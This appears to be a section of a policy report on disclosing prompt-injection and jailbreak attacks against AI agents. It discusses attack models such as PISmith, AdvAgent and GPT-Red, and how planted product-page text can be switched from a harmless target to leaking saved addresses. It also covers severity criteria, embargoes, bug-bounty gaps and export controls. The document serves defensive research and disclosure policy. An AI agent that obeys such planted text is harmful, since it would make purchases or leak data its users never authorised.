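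The results of He and colleagues suggest a test for attack models that are presented as a way to improve defences. Researchers could train an agent on the model's attacks, then report how well the agent resists unfamiliar attacks and how many ordinary tasks it can still complete. PISmith broke far more cases than RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but this test would have shown that its attacks weren't reliably better for training. For retargetable attacks, the test should include goals absent from the training, since an attacker would try those next.

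## Who should get the tools and the findings?

Outsiders can run that test only if they can get the attack model or its texts. The groups that build these models have made very different decisions about sharing them.

### Four release decisions

Xu and colleagues announced a public code release with the 2025 version of AdvAgent. The release seems to have gone ahead, because they describe code for attacking GPT, Gemini and Claude models in a third-party copy of the repository's front page. How much a stranger gains depends on whether the release includes the trained attack model. An attacker who has the model can skip the training, but one who has only the code must pay for the training and for many queries to a victim agent. Openness also helped others check the results. When the Genesis team ran AdvAgent themselves, they got much lower success rates than Xu and colleagues had reported.

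OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, separate from the models it deploys, so that criminals can't use the skills GPT-Red learned in training. It has published a description of the training, the results and a sample attack that hijacks GPT-5.1 but fails on GPT-5.6. The secrecy prevents outside checks and also stops small developers from training their own agents on GPT-Red's attacks. PISmith, whose university developers released its code, is a weaker substitute.

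*Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) tests a detector against malware that adapts to its surroundings, on ordinary computers rather than AI agents. Luo released the detector, the test protocols, a log of the results and a "de-weaponized" version of the program that generates variants of the malware. Luo withheld the malware itself, describing only its general design and statistics about its behaviour. Other researchers can run the detector, but without the full malware they can't reproduce its 93% detection rate.

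Dziemian and colleagues gave the UK and US government institutes the full data from their competition. Researchers elsewhere can't use the failed attempts to estimate how often the most versatile attack failed.

### When a harmless demonstration isn't harmless

Researchers who don't want to enable attacks often demonstrate a flaw without doing damage. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (Bui, Iannone and colleagues, 2026) calls an exploit "weaponized" if its payload is harmful and a proof of concept if its payload is harmless.

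Publishing only the proof of concept is fairly safe when an attack has one fixed target. An image that makes an agent click a harmless button is of little use to someone who wants the agent to click a different one. But if the attack is a retargetable text, a reader can replace the harmless request with a harmful one. A demonstration that makes an agent buy kettle A may therefore give a thief most of what they need, even though the researcher never wrote a harmful version.

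The same question applies to Luo's generator. Luo describes the removal of the dangerous parts as structural, which suggests they would be hard to put back. Someone independent would need to try restoring them to check this.

### The MLCommons criteria

Maple and colleagues set out explicit release rules for the MLCommons benchmark. They say a release decision should take into account how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, how easily attackers can exploit it at scale, whether developers can patch it, and what downstream consequences it could have. The benchmark tests jailbreaks of chat models, but these criteria apply equally well to agents.

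MLCommons publishes overall grades, broad categories of attack and the error rates of its automated judge. It withholds the exact prompts, reusable templates and code, and doesn't reveal which attacks it used within each category. Auditors and trusted researchers can see this material under controlled conditions. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

Maple and colleagues treat every release as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm. They also ask whether attackers lack information or physical resources. Withholding a working attack text therefore does more to hinder our seller, who already has a product page, than a thief who still needs access to a company's systems.

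Keeping the test prompts secret also prevents developers from training on them, which could improve their scores without making their models much safer. For this reason, MLCommons gives developers a general account of what went wrong but does not share its test prompts.

The accuracy of findings also matters when deciding whether to publish them. MLCommons has not published how each model did on each type of harm, partly because its automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. Maple and colleagues want margins of error before they publish such sensitive results. This seems right, since a false claim that one company's model is easy to break could harm the company and attract attackers to its model.

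### Should controllability be a separate criterion?

The release rules don't define scalability, so controllability could count as part of it. But an attack can have either property without the other. The false news item that misleads a thousand trading agents scales well, even though it has only a single target. Text planted in one company's support system might let an attacker steal any file the agent can open, but it would still reach only that agent.

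Controllability has more to do with severity. A reviewer who sees an attack sell the wrong kettle may rate it as mild, but the attacker can choose a worse target. Let $R$ be the set of targets an attacker might try, $h_g$ the harm done by reaching target $g$, and $q_g$ the chance that the attack still works after a switch to $g$. The reviewer should then consider

$$\max_{g \in R} \; q_g h_g$$

and not just the harm in the demonstration. Suppose the wrong kettle costs a user $20, while a leaked address and order history cost $500, and the attack works after 30% of switches to the second target (all invented figures). The severity is then $150 per user, over seven times what the demonstration suggests. A reviewer who goes strictly by the worst realistic harm would use the full $500.

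Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks comes closer to including controllability. It adds up four scores: how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. The second score, breadth, covers much of what controllability means, but it also seems to count how many systems an attacker can hit, which confuses the number of goals with the number of victims.

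Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating because of the fourth score, discoverability. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero, while a public one gets the maximum.

Controllability should probably have its own line in a release review, but it should feed into the severity rating instead of adding points to the total, so that reviewers don't count the same danger twice. One objection is that only AdvAgent has measured a retargeting rate, so reviewers would mostly be guessing. They could guess less by testing the attack on a few new targets in a closed environment, including a new action and a new kind of harm. That would take much less work than building the attack did.

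### Three ways to disclose an attack

Security researchers have argued about disclosure for decades. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the two main positions. Under full disclosure, researchers publish a flaw to force defenders to act. Under responsible disclosure, now usually called coordinated disclosure, they tell the affected company privately and give it time to prepare a fix before publishing.

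Full disclosure gives small developers the same information as large ones and lets anyone check the claim. It also gives attackers a head start.

Coordinated disclosure removes much of that head start, as long as nobody else finds the flaw during the embargo, when those who know about it agree to keep it secret. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) argues that it is no longer safe to assume this. Several groups using language models had reported the same software flaw while the first report was still under embargo, so a criminal with a similar model might have found it too. Bachmeyer would refuse embargoes for such flaws and develop the patch in public.

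That advice suits software that maintainers can patch quickly, but it is riskier for agents, because retraining takes longer and may only partly work. Bachmeyer's point about rediscovery may well apply to agents, though, since attack models tend to converge on a few successful methods. A short embargo with a fixed end date seems better than an open-ended one or none.

Coordination also takes work. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer, describing a seemingly endless flood of vulnerability reports from researchers using language models. Controllability could make this worse for agents. If a researcher reports the kettle A and kettle B versions separately, somebody has to read both to discover that they describe one weakness.

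The third option is to give the full details only to vetted researchers. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, models with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance. Testers with that much access can find problems that outsiders would miss, but if the developer chooses the testers, it can leave out its critics.

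Vetting can also favour organisations that can pay. In *AI Openness*, Saini describes services that collect flaws found by AI models, prepare fixes privately and deliver them to paying subscribers or approved members before the public learns of the flaws. The justification is that attackers can turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours. If so, everyone outside the group is at greater risk once the patch comes out, and a small business that relies on free software may be the last to get it.

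### Protection for researchers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). Both companies' programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks require a non-disclosure agreement, which can stop a researcher from discussing a jailbreak even after the company fixes it. The agreement may also stop them from warning other developers whose models have the same weakness.

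Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google prefers people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products, arguing that a disclosure programme isn't the right solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both work in AI safety research and would benefit from better reporting channels, but the gaps they describe are specific enough to check.

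Researchers also face legal risk. Trying to get harmful output from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not cover jailbreaks, which companies often exclude from their security programmes.

Security programmes that exclude jailbreaks often accept reports of stolen data, so a company may well accept an indirect prompt injection that leaks a user's address. It might reject the same attack if the researcher demonstrated it by using it to sell a kettle. Researchers who report an attack that can be switched to new targets should therefore say which other targets it can reach.

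Testing an agent can also involve several companies. If a researcher plants text in a real shop, the shop, the agent's developer and a payment company may all have grounds to object, and a promise from one not to object doesn't bind the others. Other customers' agents might also read the text. A researcher can avoid most of these problems by using a private test shop and their own accounts, although the results may then be less realistic.

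Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay for reports, and it covers only one kind of risk.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer at once. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that centre's existing process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) also argues for more third-party testing and better coordination.

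### Export controls

Governments have already tried to restrict tools for breaking into computers. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their list of controlled exports. According to Happe and colleagues, critics objected that the rules hindered ordinary security work, such as sharing information about flaws across borders and running international bug bounties. After protests from researchers and companies between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to adopt the original wording, and the member countries narrowed the rules. The EU controls intrusion software under a 2021 regulation, which has drawn similar criticism.

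The same problem would arise with attack models, because a developer testing an agent needs the same capabilities as a criminal hijacking one. Enforcement would be even harder, because a planted text may be only a few sentences long and a four-billion-parameter attack model is small enough to copy easily. Export controls might slow the sale of a finished commercial tool, but they would do little to stop the spread of a text that is already public.

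After reports of a jailbreak that unlocked cyber capabilities in Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted the model instead of the attack. It cut off access in June 2026, within days of the model's release. The export controls ended on 1 July, and Anthropic announced plans for the severity scale and the reporting programme (Quartz, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure explains why Anthropic's cyber programme is so much more open than its biological one. If they are right, governments may achieve more by requiring developers to accept reports than by controlling researchers' tools. But this is one episode, and the restriction also cut off legitimate users.

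### A weakness that only one vendor can fix

Suppose a researcher finds a text that makes shopping agents buy kettle A. It works on a vendor's hosted agent and on an open-weight model that thousands of small businesses have downloaded to order supplies. When the researcher switches the target in a private test shop, the text gets the agent to buy kettle B almost every time and to reveal a saved address about a third of the time.

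| Criterion | What the researcher finds | What it means for release |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The wrong kettle is a small loss, but a leaked address is worse | Rate the attack by the leak |
| Transferability | The text works on both models | Tell both developers at the same time |
| Scalability | Any seller can put the text on a product page | Don't publish the text during the embargo |
| Patchability | The vendor can update every hosted agent, but nobody can update the downloaded copies | A fix from the vendor doesn't make the text safe to publish |
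| Controllability | A new target needs only a small edit | Treat the kettle demonstration as a working attack |

The researcher reports the attack privately to both developers. The researcher shares some of the switched versions and keeps others back, to check later whether the fix covers targets the developers haven't seen. The vendor can then update its agent, much as OpenAI does when it finds attacks on its browser agent, and the open-weight developer can release a safer model for those who will install it.

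Once the vendor's fix works, whether the researcher should publish the text depends mainly on the harm attackers could still do to businesses with old copies of the model. The hosted agents hardly affect the decision, because they are now mostly safe either way. If attackers have a 30% chance of discovering the attack on their own, the earlier formula implies that, for publication to reduce the harm, it would have to lead those businesses to prevent more than 70% of it. That seems unlikely when many of them don't know which model they are running.

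A warning without the attack text is a better choice. It can name the affected versions, explain what an attacker could do and advise businesses to update the model or approve every payment themselves. This could lead businesses to take many of the same precautions without giving anyone a finished attack. Vetted researchers could have the full text so that someone other than the vendor can check the fix.

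Businesses might also want to test their own agents, but any test has to show the agent the attack, and whoever runs the agent can then read it in the agent's records. Using a harmless target in the test wouldn't help, since a reader could replace it with a harmful one. A testing service would therefore have to vet its customers, and some of the small businesses that most need it might not bother to apply.

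The decision changes if criminals start using the attack. Publication then needs to prevent only a little harm to be worthwhile, and the people who run filters need the attack's wording to search for it.
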